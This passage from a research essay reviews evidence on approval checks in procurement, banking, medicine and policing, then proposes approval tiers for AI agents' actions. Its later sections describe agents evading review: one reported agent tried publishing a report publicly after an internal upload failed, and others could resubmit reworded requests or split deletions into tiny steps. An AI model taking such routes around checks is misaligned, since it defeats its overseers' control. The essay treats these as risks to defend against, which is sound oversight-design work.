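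The auditor examines the paperwork after the pens have arrived, so this approval does little to improve the choice of vendor. It also gives officers more reason to worry about paperwork than about price. In a survey, many more officers said that incomplete documents would severely damage their careers than said overpaying would. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) reports that offices paid anywhere from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

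In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly divided about 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups and worked with the government to change the process for some of them. One group carried on as before. The second received more autonomy in two ways. Each officer got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average officer's budget, to spend without the auditor's prior approval. For the rest of the budget, the finance department gave officers and auditors a fixed list of the documents an auditor could demand.

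The third group kept the old approval process but could earn a bonus of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. The fourth group received both the autonomy and the bonuses.

Cash purchases still had to follow the same rules, and auditors could examine them after the end of the financial year, so the experiment did not test purchasing without any checks. It replaced prior approval with later review for a small part of the budget, and limited what the approver could ask for on the rest.

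### Lower prices with less prior approval

The researchers collected details of about 21,000 purchases over two years, all of standard goods such as printer paper and cleaning products. They recorded each item's features to compare the prices of comparable items, and made random visits to check that the records were accurate. Officers had the extra autonomy only in the second year.

Autonomy lowered prices by about 9%, and officers didn't buy worse goods or different quantities. Bonuses alone lowered prices by 3%, which could easily be due to chance. Both effects varied greatly between auditors. Bandiera and colleagues sorted auditors by the share of purchases each approved in the last month of the financial year. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of that month, so a high share suggests the auditor had been holding requests back.

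| Change in prices | All auditors | Auditors who approved promptly | Auditors who held approvals back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 9% lower | About zero | Up to 20% lower |
| Bonuses alone | 3% lower, possibly by chance | 6% lower | About zero |

The 20% is the most favourable estimate, and the paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 15%. The split by type of auditor is weaker evidence than the overall result. The researchers hadn't planned it in advance, and although officers were randomly assigned to groups, auditors weren't randomly assigned to districts, so districts with slow auditors may differ in other ways. The pattern did hold up in several checks, such as allowing for officers who submitted their paperwork late.

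### Why delay raised prices

A vendor who expects to wait months for payment will charge more, but that can explain only part of the saving. If the cash let officers avoid six-month waits on a tenth of their budgets, vendors would have had to be charging 85% extra for the wait to account for a saving of 8.5% of the whole budget. That is equivalent to an interest rate of 242% a year. This calculation leaves out any time saved by the document list, but the rate is too high to be plausible.

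Officers' own behaviour seems to have mattered more. Those with autonomy spent 16% more time on procurement, but less of it negotiating with the auditor. They also cared less about whether vendors gave them credit or helped them get approvals, so they could choose them on price and quality. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the extra time explains 62% of the fall in prices in districts with slow auditors.

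This also explains why bonuses worked only when auditors acted promptly. A bonus can motivate an officer to look harder for a bargain, but it gives the officer no control over an auditor who keeps the vendor waiting.

The auditors may have been corrupt, or they may just have been slow, since both kinds would leave approvals until the end of the year. To work out when an approver does more harm than good, Bandiera and colleagues use a simple model in which officers and auditors are each either "aligned", meaning that they act in citizens' interests, or "misaligned", meaning corrupt or lazy. They illustrate it with these assumed prices for the same item:

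| | No prior approval | Aligned auditor | Misaligned auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned auditor lowers the price by 10 when the officer is misaligned. A misaligned auditor raises it by 35 when the officer is aligned, and by 15 when the officer is also misaligned, because both want something from the vendor. If half of all officers are misaligned, the average price is 111.5 without auditors, 106.5 with aligned auditors and 136.5 with misaligned ones. On these figures, prior approval raises prices if more than one auditor in six is misaligned. The threshold depends on the assumed prices, but an approver can do harm even when many of the officers they check are misaligned.

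### Applying the result to irreversible actions

The finding about delay probably applies well beyond stationery. An approver who can hold a request for months and keep asking for more evidence has a lot of power over the proposer. A fixed list of required evidence limits that power without removing the check. Engineers who want to delete an obsolete database would also benefit from knowing what a reviewer will ask for.

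The case for letting people act first and reviewing them later is much weaker for actions that can't be undone, because an audit can't bring back a database that has no backup. The experiment was also too small to detect rare disasters. If the purchases were spread evenly across groups and years, officers with autonomy alone made about 2,600 purchases while they had it. Even if none of those went badly wrong, the true rate of disasters could be as high as about one in 900. At that rate, actions that can each cause $200,000 of damage, like the database deletion in the opening example, would have an expected loss of about $220 each.

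Bandiera and colleagues checked whether autonomy had occasionally led to outrageous prices, and found that the highest prices had, if anything, fallen. They calculate that corruption scandals would need to cost more than 10 million rupees, or about $100,000, to justify the strict rules. That is reassuring for stationery purchases, but a single bad deletion in the opening example would cost twice as much.

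The experiment is also weak evidence about seniority, because the auditors belonged to a separate agency and were not the officers' superiors. They checked documents and did not necessarily know anything about the goods being bought, such as pens. Review by someone who knows more than the proposer about the action could justify a considerable delay.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a loan file

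Bankers distinguish between hard information, such as a credit score, and soft information, such as a business plan that the owner explains to a loan officer. Soft information is hard to reduce to a number and becomes less useful away from where it was collected. Banks that rely on it therefore generally have the same person or a small group collect the information and make the decision, according to the *Small Business Lending Survey 2024* from the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits.

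Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined how the use of the two kinds of information changes when a file moves up a hierarchy. They used the files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer visited each firm, interviewed its managers and scored it from 1 to 7 on qualities such as the professionalism of its management. Each file also contained the firm's audited accounts. Depending on the case, either the loan officer or someone at one of four higher levels made the final decision. Loan officers decided 27% of cases, and the second level decided 37%.

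Liberti and Mian found that approvers from the third level upwards relied much less on the loan officer's judgement, and more on the firm's accounts, than approvers at lower levels did. At those higher levels, a better score from the officer raised the approved loan by a much smaller proportion. The change was sudden and appeared only when the approver worked in a different region from the loan officer, which suggests that distance reduces reliance on the officer's judgement more than rank does.

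The bank sent larger and riskier loans to higher levels, and approvers at any level might rely more on accounts for those loans. But the bank's manual set the approval level before the loan officer gathered detailed information, using rules with sharp cut-offs. This let the researchers control for the characteristics the bank used, such as loan size. They also compared firms assessed by the same loan officer, so the result doesn't depend on better loan officers having more authority. The pattern held in both comparisons.

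Two further findings support the idea that knowledge was lost before it reached senior approvers. The most subjective scores, such as those for management, lost more influence than scores based partly on verifiable facts. Scores from experienced loan officers lost less influence, perhaps because distant approvers had learned how to interpret them.

Liberti's earlier paper on the same bank, *How Does Organizational Form Matter?* (2005), compared loans approved at the same level but in different places. Approvers inside the branch used soft information more than those outside it. Higher-level approvers also used it more when a borrower's accounts were unreliable, for example because a top-quality auditor hadn't endorsed them. Distant approvers can therefore use a colleague's judgement when they have little other information to rely on.

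These findings don't show that distant approvers made worse decisions. The researchers measured how much approvers relied on each kind of information, not how many borrowers defaulted, and their data exclude rejected applications. A distant approver who discounts a glowing report may be ignoring real knowledge or sensibly allowing for a loan officer's enthusiasm. The loan officer may also have tried less hard to learn about the firm because someone else had the formal authority to decide.

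### Making loan officers answer for their ratings

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its state-owned banks began preparing for foreign competition. At one large bank, groups of loan officers had rated borrowers' credit, and no individual was responsible for the ratings. After a reform, a named officer signed each rating and could be held liable if an inaccurate rating led to a bad loan.

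In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from 2004 to 2006. The ratings ran from 1 for the riskiest borrowers to 8 for the safest. Borrowers' characteristics, such as their profits, debts and past defaults, explained about 8% of the variation in ratings before the reform and 23% afterwards. Before the reform, borrowers who had defaulted in the previous year received ratings about 0.2 points better than those of similar firms. Afterwards, their ratings were about 0.4 points worse.

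The new ratings also became better predictors of whether borrowers would repay, and had more influence on the interest rates the bank charged. The effects on interest rates were stronger in coastal provinces, where officers had the strongest incentives to produce good information. This fits the idea that personal responsibility made officers more careful. But no comparison bank kept the old system, and the economy and the borrowers changed too. The average borrower's assets rose from 201 million to 354 million yuan, and larger firms may simply keep better accounts.

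The reform kept senior approval, though people sometimes describe it as decentralisation. A committee of senior branch officials, chaired by the branch president, still voted on each loan. The reform mainly improved the information that reached the committee. This supports making proposers accountable for what they tell an approver, rather than letting them decide alone.

Familiarity between the loan officer and the branch president also seems to help. For 2,597 loans after the reform, Qian and colleagues knew how long the two had worked together, on average about 1.7 years. Ratings predicted repayment better when the pair had worked together longer. This held after the researchers controlled for each person's experience and the loan officer's record, although branches may still have kept their most reliable pairs together.

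### When proposers expect a correction

A proposer who expects an approver to cut a request has a reason to ask for too much. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found this at six Swiss banks that lent to small businesses. The study covered 10,568 credit ratings of 3,661 clients, proposed by 580 loan officers between 2006 and 2013. More than three-quarters of the ratings needed a credit officer's approval under the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to check a decision.

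A computer model first scored each client's finances, and this score fed into a rating from 1 to 8. The loan officer could influence the rating by answering seven questions about the business, such as how well it was managed, or by openly overriding the result. Loan officers wanted good ratings for their clients because their pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent. The credit officers had no such incentive.

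For similar clients, loan officers proposed ratings that were 0.2 points higher on average when the ratings needed approval, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full point. Credit officers reversed about one in six of the overrides but rarely corrected generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers relied more on those answers and less on overrides, perhaps because they had learned what the approvers would notice.

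Credit officers' corrections removed only part of the extra generosity. When approval was required, loan officers' choices raised ratings by an average of 0.28 points and credit officers lowered them by 0.12, for a net increase of 0.16. When no approval was required, loan officers raised ratings by only 0.06. The group that needed approval included larger firms, so it may have deserved slightly better ratings. Still, these banks seem to have ended up with more generous ratings where a second person checked them.

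The clearest test of whether approval caused the inflation is to compare similar loan officers within one bank, but only one of the six banks had enough ratings of both kinds. The estimated effect at that bank was 0.16 points. When the researchers adjusted for the loan officers' experience, it fell to 0.09 and could have been due to chance. Differences between banks may therefore explain some of the overall result.

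Brown and colleagues also checked whether loan officers and credit officers could predict defaults, using 3,889 ratings at two banks, 161 of which were followed by a default within a year. Loan officers' adjustments helped predict defaults. Among financially weak clients whose ratings didn't need approval, those whom loan officers had moved up by one point were about 4 percentage points less likely to default. The average default rate was 12.5%. Credit officers' corrections had no clear relationship with default.

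So the approvers changed many ratings without measurably improving them. With only 161 defaults, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The credit officers may also have prevented even more inflated proposals, an effect that a comparison of their corrections wouldn't show.

### A second approver who halved mortgage defaults

The best evidence for a second approver in lending comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers could approve safer applications themselves, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval. The bank set the cutoff using a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Applications just on either side of the cutoff should be similar, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from the risk manager's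 involvement.

Among mortgages for 90–100% of a home's value, 4.4% of those just on the safer side of the line defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those just on the riskier side, which needed approval. After allowing for the normal rise in risk from one rating to the next, Berg estimates that the check cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. After the bank moved the line in May 2009, defaults fell sharply among the types of loan that now needed approval, and their odds of default fell by nearly 60% relative to loans whose treatment hadn't changed.

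Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, usually within a day or two. That could look like rubber-stamping, but the default rates suggest otherwise. Suppose that 5% of borrowers would have defaulted without the check and 2.5% of those approved did so with it, which is close to Berg's own rough estimate. If refusals explain the whole improvement, 100 applications would divide as follows:

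| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Refused | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The check would catch three of the five defaults, or 60%, but the bank would also refuse 17 of the 95 sound applications. On loans of €100,000, the bank expected to recover about 69% after a default, so stopping three defaults would save about €93,000. The 17 sound loans would have earned about €34,000 over two years at Berg's margin of roughly 1% a year. The check would therefore save money if each review cost less than about €590. Over a longer period, the bank would lose more income from the refused borrowers, but more of them would also default.

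Loan officers sometimes bypassed risk managers by changing the figures they entered so that an application wouldn't need approval. This could have distorted the comparison by moving the worst applications into the group that didn't need approval. When Berg used the original figures instead, the estimated fall in defaults shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Why the second check worked in one place and not the other

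Berg attributes the improvement to opposing incentives. The bank paid loan officers by how much they lent, but paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them for excessive defaults. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, and the application left out the cost of repairs. A risk manager has a reason to ask about this omission, which a loan officer has a reason to overlook.

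The risk managers' greater experience doesn't seem to explain the result. Berg found that they helped about equally whether the loan officer had handled many or few applications in the past year. If they succeeded because they had seen more applications, they should have helped inexperienced loan officers most. But the study has no group in which the second approver was another loan officer, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from incentives, the risk managers' training, or simply having a second check.

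The Swiss credit officers also had different incentives from the loan officers, so opposing incentives can't be enough on their own. One difference is the kind of information needed to judge the loan. A mortgage depends largely on the borrower's income and the value of the house, which a risk manager can check from documents. A small-business loan may depend on whether the owner is a good manager, which is harder to judge without meeting them. The approver then depends heavily on what the proposer chooses to write down, as with the Carter Page applications.

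The two studies also measured different things. Berg compared loans that needed a second approval with similar loans that didn't, which captures every effect of the rule, including any extra care by loan officers. Brown and colleagues tested whether individual corrections predicted defaults. The Swiss approvers were adjusting a rating that later influenced a loan's terms, while Berg's risk managers could refuse the loan. The Swiss results are therefore a reason to doubt second approval where soft information matters, but they don't show that it failed to reduce defaults there.

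Corruption can also change whether adding approval helps or hurts. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig studied a reorganisation of about 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that became more hierarchical lent less freely and wrote more standardised contracts, and their loans performed worse. But hierarchy worked better in places with a lot of corruption, probably because local staff found it harder to give out loans for personal gain. In Punjab, by contrast, prior approval gave the auditors a chance to extract something for themselves. Whether another approval reduces corruption therefore depends on who is more likely to be corrupt, the approver or the person seeking approval.

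Banks can also get more honest information without adding an approver. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely moved borrowers from one loan officer to another. Officers tended to hide bad news that reflected poorly on their own judgement, but when they expected a successor to take over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. It is better for an officer's career to report a problem than to have a successor discover it. The successor cannot block the original loan, so this later review improves what the bank knows without making the borrower wait for another signature.

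## What separates the approvals that work from those that do not

The table compares the cases. "Unknown" means the studies and official reports on a case don't give the figure. The table marks cases where the only published time includes waiting.

| Case | Who approves | Requests per approver | Time per decision | Refused or amended | What the approver sees beyond the proposer's account | Bypasses | Evidence on whether approval helps |
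|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents' permission prompts | The user | Dozens to hundreds a day | Unknown | 3% | The user's own aims and files | Prompts turned off, broad permission rules | Good on catch rate, none on rank |
| Releases of AI models | Company leaders | Few | Unknown | Unknown | An internal group's review | Unknown | Almost none |
| Software change boards | Managers and specialists | Unknown | Unknown | Under 10% refused | Other teams' plans | Emergency changes | Weak |
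| Utah search warrants | A judge | About 280 in three years | 3 minutes | 7% at first, 2% in the end | Usually nothing | Emergency searches | Good on speed, weak on correctness |
| FISA applications | FBI and Justice Department leaders, then a judge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Very little | Unknown | Good on errors, weak on what approval adds |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | An FBI lawyer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Emergencies, untracked searches | Moderate for large batches |
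| Section 60 police searches | A chief officer or inspector | Unknown | 45 minutes to over two hours, with waiting | Unknown | Local knowledge, if an inspector | Unknown | Weak on rank |
| Air strikes on Islamic State | A commander, depending on expected harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Often video and other intelligence | Self-defence strikes | Weak |
| AI-proposed targets in Gaza | An intelligence officer | Dozens a day | About 20 seconds | Unknown | Mainly whether the target is a man | Unknown | Weak and disputed |
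| Autonomous weapons | Three senior officials | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A working group's file | Waiver for urgent need | None |
| Hospital ward rounds | A senior doctor | A ward's patients | Unknown | Unknown | The patient | Unknown | Randomised but inconclusive |
| Restricted antibiotics | An infection specialist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Laboratory results | Urgent doses, other drugs | Mixed, partly from trials |
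| Second psychiatric opinions | A consultant psychiatrist | Unknown | 16 to 21 days, with waiting | 21% | The patient, mostly online | Urgent treatment | None on patients' health |
| Purchasing in Punjab | A government auditor | Unknown | Up to months, with waiting | Unknown | Documents only | Unknown | Strong, randomised |
| Swiss business credit ratings | A credit officer | Unknown | Unknown | One in six overrides | The borrower's accounts | Generous answers that approvers rarely correct | Moderate |
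| European mortgages | A risk manager | Unknown | One or two days, with waiting | About 20% | Documents on income and the house | Altered figures | Strong |

There is reasonably good evidence that three of these checks helped: risk managers' review of mortgages, specialists' approval of first-day antibiotics, and FBI lawyers' approval of large batches of searches. Users' approval of agents' commands and checks by Punjab's slow auditors did badly. The other checks may have helped, done harm or made no difference.

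Only five cases have fairly clear results, so an explanation could easily fit them all by luck. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple answers. For example, one approver had few requests and still missed the danger, so a light workload doesn't guarantee a good decision.

### How many requests each approver handles

The approver's workload is unknown in 11 of the 16 rows, but it clearly matters for AI agents. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, and users refuse a much larger share of an agent's plans than of its prompts, which are far more common.

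A rough comparison of judicial districts suggests that workload doesn't explain why Utah's judges were so quick. In De Figueiredo and colleagues' 148 weeks of data, the busiest district received about 108 applications a week and the quietest about five, yet the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both. Each district typically had one judge on call at a time. Even in the busiest district, 15 applications a day at three minutes each would take only 45 minutes.

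On-call judges also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, so a judge with five search warrants may still have had a busy week. But if judges reviewed search warrants quickly mainly because they had so many, a twentyfold difference in number should have had some visible effect on review times. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of Utah's judiciary dispute the study's conclusions.

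The team behind the Kabul strike had eight hours to follow one car and still reached the wrong conclusion. A light workload gives approvers time to examine a request, but they also need something to check it against.

### Facts that the proposer did not supply

Approvers may need their own access to the facts. A mortgage risk manager can check a borrower's income from documents. The officials who signed the Carter Page applications saw little beyond the FBI's account, and Utah's judges rarely speak to the officer before deciding. However, the Kabul team had live video and misread it, and the trial of senior doctors at the bedside didn't show a clear fall in errors. Approvers may also need to form their own view before hearing someone else's.

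Hospitals have tried having two nurses check a drug separately. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, can't show whether separate checks reduce errors, because nurses almost never made the independent checks that the hospital required. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of widely varying quality. Only one of its three good-quality studies linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

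A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, provides better evidence. In simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with a colleague who checked separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%, but double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

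If each nurse in a pair had caught 66.3% of errors and their misses had been unrelated, together they would have caught about 89%. The second nurse actually added only half that improvement. One reason is that people made less effort when they knew a colleague would also check. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. In Cymek's experiment, inspectors who couldn't see each other's marks showed no such drop in effort.

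Another likely reason is that two people can be misled by the same thing. *Independent Double Checks*, from the American medication safety institute ISMP, distinguishes a person's own slips, such as an arithmetic error, from mistakes caused by their surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. In the Carter Page case, the same omissions misled one senior official after another.

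Telling the checker exactly what to verify can help a lot. In a simulation that ISMP describes, nurses doing a second check with a general checklist noticed 15% of cases where the medicine was for the wrong patient. With a checklist that prompted them to verify the patient's identity, they noticed 80%.

Anthropic has built a similar step into its automated check. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the check receives the current state of the files, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's assessment that nothing will be lost.

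### Knowledge, rank and accountability

None of the cases isolates a benefit from the approver's rank. The evidence that relevant knowledge helps is somewhat stronger, and comes mainly from the antibiotic specialists. ACEP Now's *Cross Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* reports a randomised trial in emergency departments, which found that doctors could reduce medical errors by systematically cross-checking one another's cases. The trial tested a second doctor's involvement, so it shows that a check can help without a senior approver, though a senior one might have done as well or better.

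The nursing trial gives no reason to think that experienced people checking alone will catch more errors than less experienced people. Experienced nurses checking alone caught 63% of errors, while nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73%. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this doesn't show that experience made nurses worse. Independent double-checking raised the experienced nurses' rate to 82.5% but didn't significantly improve the early-career nurses' rate. In the mortgage study, the risk managers' opposing incentives explained the benefit better than their greater experience did.

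Seniority can also weaken a check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) lists deference to authority among the common reasons double-checks fail, because a confident colleague can talk a checker out of a correct suspicion. Junior nurses may hesitate to question medicine a senior nurse has prepared. A company that sends every risky request to its head of engineering therefore still needs someone who can refuse the head's own requests.

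Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with unusually few accidents, describes five principles, one of which is deference to expertise. AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality, defines this as understanding that the person closest to a safety threat may know more about it than the person of highest status. On a ward, this could mean that a nurse who sees a patient getting worse can stop a procedure that a surgeon has approved.

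The evidence that deferring to expertise improves outcomes is weak. In *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice*, Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2022) found that healthcare systems that adopted the principles had better outcomes, but they rated the level of evidence as low and called for studies with control groups. Hospitals that adopt the principles may also be improving in other ways. Even convincing evidence that the whole programme works wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from deferring to expertise. It is also a problem to study only organisations with few accidents, because those with many accidents may defer to expertise just as often.

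Seniority could still help by making proposers justify themselves to someone important. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on the effects of having to justify a judgement. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and are free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

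Tetlock argues that people who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them examine their own reasoning. An engineer who has worked for the same manager for years may know which arguments will get a request approved, so preparing for that manager could improve how the engineer presents the request without improving the decision.

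The evidence from banks fits this only in part. Loan officers reported more bad news when they expected an unknown successor to take over the file, as the theory predicts. But at the Chinese bank, ratings predicted repayment better when the loan officer and branch president had worked together longer. Familiarity may help a proposer guess what an approver wants to hear, but it also helps the approver judge how far to trust the proposer.

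The condition about past decisions suggests a problem with renewals. James Comey signed three successive applications to monitor Carter Page, and by the third, refusing could have looked like admitting that the first two were mistakes. A new approver wouldn't have had that reason to continue, but would have had the same incomplete text.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply this research to intelligence analysts. They treat the audience's status as one of several features an organisation can vary, along with whether the audience's views are known and whether it is collaborative or adversarial. An organisation that chooses a senior audience therefore still has much of the design to decide.

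### Fast answers and slow ones

The best evidence that slow approval does harm comes from Punjab, where extra autonomy saved money only if auditors had been delaying requests. The pressure on software teams to batch their changes is further evidence. But speed alone doesn't make approval work. Utah's judges answered within minutes, while the risk managers who halved mortgage defaults usually took a day or two.

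The harm from waiting depends on how quickly the action loses its value. A patient with septic shock may die during a two-day wait that would matter little to a house buyer. An approval deadline that is right for deleting old records could therefore be far too long for repairing a live payment system.

Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the effort of getting a warrant was useful because it discouraged police from applying unless they were confident of their grounds. Well over half of American states now let officers apply electronically from anywhere with a phone signal. Judges were already quick in the 1980s, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is about the requests officers make. Testing it would require comparing the quality of applications before and after states allowed electronic applications.

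The effort of requesting approval may also deter good requests, as FBI officials feared when staff stopped running some searches. This effort is most useful when it falls mainly on bad requests. For example, requiring evidence of a tested backup mainly burdens engineers who don't have one, while a two-week wait burdens everyone.

### When a bypass cancels out a better approver

If an approver stops a share c of the harmful proposals they see, but a share b of all harmful proposals bypass review, the approver stops only c × (1 − b) of the total. In the opening example, a colleague caught 50% of harmful deletions and the head of engineering caught 60%. If a quarter of harmful deletions bypass the head, the head stops only 45% of the total, less than the colleague would stop with no bypass. The head's advantage disappears once one in six harmful deletions bypasses review.

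The longer people wait for a senior approver's answer, the more reason they have to look for a way around approval. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share who had written rules allowing such commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. When users switch to the automated check, Anthropic sets aside the broadest of these rules, because they would let commands skip the check.

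The two disastrous strikes in Syria, which both skipped the normal review, fit this explanation well. The mortgage evidence fits less well, because some loan officers altered figures to avoid review and defaults still fell sharply, probably because most risky applications reached a risk manager anyway. Similarly, one hospital let doctors order two drugs overnight without approval, and there was no obvious rush of overnight orders. A bypass does most damage when it attracts the requests that an approver would have refused, so counting how often people use it isn't enough to judge the harm.

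Organisations need some way to bypass normal approval in emergencies. After studying failed changes, participants in the FCA's workshops emphasised strict governance of emergency changes and review by subject experts. This would keep some check on urgent changes, but their recommendation is not evidence of how many failures it would prevent.

### How AI agents differ from human proposers

People proposed the actions in every case except the AI agents' prompts and the targets in Gaza, which limited the number of requests. More than 3,200 officers in Utah applied for about ten warrants each in nearly three years. An AI agent could make ten requests in a minute, and a company can run thousands of agents at once. A senior approver who copes well with people's requests could therefore be overwhelmed within a day of agents being deployed, even if the agents' proposals are no worse than people's.

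Agents can also write a persuasive case for any request. A police officer with weak grounds for a search may give vague written reasons, because inventing good ones takes effort and, under oath, risks prosecution. An agent can easily write a fluent argument for or against deleting a database, so the approver can infer very little from the quality of the writing. This is another reason for approvers to look up the facts before reading the agent's explanation.

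The threat of refusal may also have less effect on an agent, which has no career to protect. A loan officer whose applications keep failing loses time and perhaps a promotion, and so has a reason to withhold weak ones. Some of the improvement in mortgages may have come from this extra care, and a company can't assume that the same rule would make an agent more careful. The share of harmful proposals might stay the same, and the approver would have to catch all those that a cautious person would have withheld.

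Agents respond to a refusal by looking for another route, which can be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. Developers could also train later agents on the refusals, though this might teach the agents to write requests that get approved rather than to make fewer harmful requests.

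Repeated requests are a particular danger. Suppose an approver catches 60% of harmful requests, and an agent rewords and resubmits each refused one. If every review were independent, 40% of harmful actions would get through on the first attempt, 78% within three attempts and 92% within five. An agent could make as many attempts as the most persistent officer in Utah within hours. An approver who remembers the earlier refusal would do better, but a rotating team might not notice that the requests are for the same action.

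Approval is easier in some ways when the request comes from an AI agent rather than a person. Refusing an agent doesn't take away a trainee's chance to learn or damage a working relationship, which doctors feared antibiotic restrictions would do. An agent doesn't get bored while it waits, and the company can give it other work. Companies can also record every command an agent runs and replay the same request to different approvers without telling them it is a replay. Hospitals and police forces can rarely compare approvers this way, so companies using agents could more easily learn whether senior approvers catch more bad requests.

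## Approval tiers for AI agents

A company can reserve careful review for the few agent actions that most need it, since it can't review every action that closely. The four tiers proposed here draw on the practices with the best evidence. Nobody appears to have tested them in combination, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

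The main questions about an action are whether the company could undo it before it did serious harm and how far the harm could spread. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) similarly sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

| | Harm stays within one project | Harm could reach customers or other teams |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo it in time | Automatic | Automated check |
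| The company can't undo it in time | Automated check | A trained approver, or two approvers if the loss could be very large |

An unusual action moves up one tier, because whoever wrote the rules probably didn't anticipate it. An agent that has restarted the same server every night for a month can keep doing so, but its first attempt to change who can log in to that server moves up a tier. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also recommend human review for novel actions in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

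Making an action reversible lowers its tier and often takes less work than reviewing it. With Railway's 48-hour delay, deleting a customer database would require the automated check instead of two approvers.

The rules should rely on facts that staff can look up, such as whether a tested backup exists and how many customers use the system. Asking people to rate the risk would give less consistent results. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI reviewers with different instructions labelled the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more, but the paper didn't test any.

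The agent shouldn't choose the tier either. Loan officers at the European bank altered figures to avoid a risk manager's review, and an agent could avoid review by splitting one deletion of 10,000 records into 10,000 single-record deletions. The software that assigns the tier should therefore assess an agent's recent actions together. It should also follow a task from one agent to another, since Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission for an action may get a second agent to do it. Anthropic checks such tasks at handover, because afterwards the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user.

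### The four tiers

| Tier | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Reading a file, editing a draft | Nobody beforehand, but the system logs the action |
| Automated check | Restarting a shared test server | Software, and people later review a sample |
| Trained approver | Sending a notice to 5,000 customers | One person who knows the system affected |
| Two approvers | Permanently deleting live customer records | A trained approver and a senior one, separately |

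The automatic tier is meant to save people's attention, since testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more prompts. Most edits to a project's files belong in this tier because the team can restore the old version. Files that later run on live systems are an exception. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the mode's check missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't monitor file edits. Edits to deployment scripts should therefore go through the automated check.

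The evidence favours software over a hurried person for the next tier, because Anthropic's check stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. The purchasing experiment in Punjab suggests that reviewing actions afterwards suits those that are small or reversible.

A trained approver has passed a practical test on the affected system. Anyone qualified can approve an action unless the agent is carrying out their task or they benefit from approval. The antibiotic trial gives some support for choosing approvers with relevant knowledge, and the mortgage study gives some support for choosing approvers with no stake in the decision.

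In the top tier, both approvers must agree, and neither sees the other's answer before deciding. In the nursing simulation, independent double-checks caught more errors than single checks. The senior approver contributes knowledge of contracts, customers and other departments, and is accountable for the result. Requiring a senior approver is the least well-supported part of the design, because no study isolates the benefit of rank itself. If the senior approver adds nothing in tests, a second trained approver would be cheaper.

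Approvers can amend a request as well as refuse it, as England's second-opinion psychiatrists do. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed system for controlling agents, sends an amended action back through the automated rules before it runs, in case the approver fixed one problem but created another.

### Actions that no approval can unlock

Some actions should remain off limits to agents whoever approves them:

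- sending passwords, access tokens or confidential customer data outside the company;
- turning off logging, monitoring or the approval system;
- giving itself or another agent wider permissions;
- deleting the last working backup;
- creating accounts or identities that could approve its own requests.

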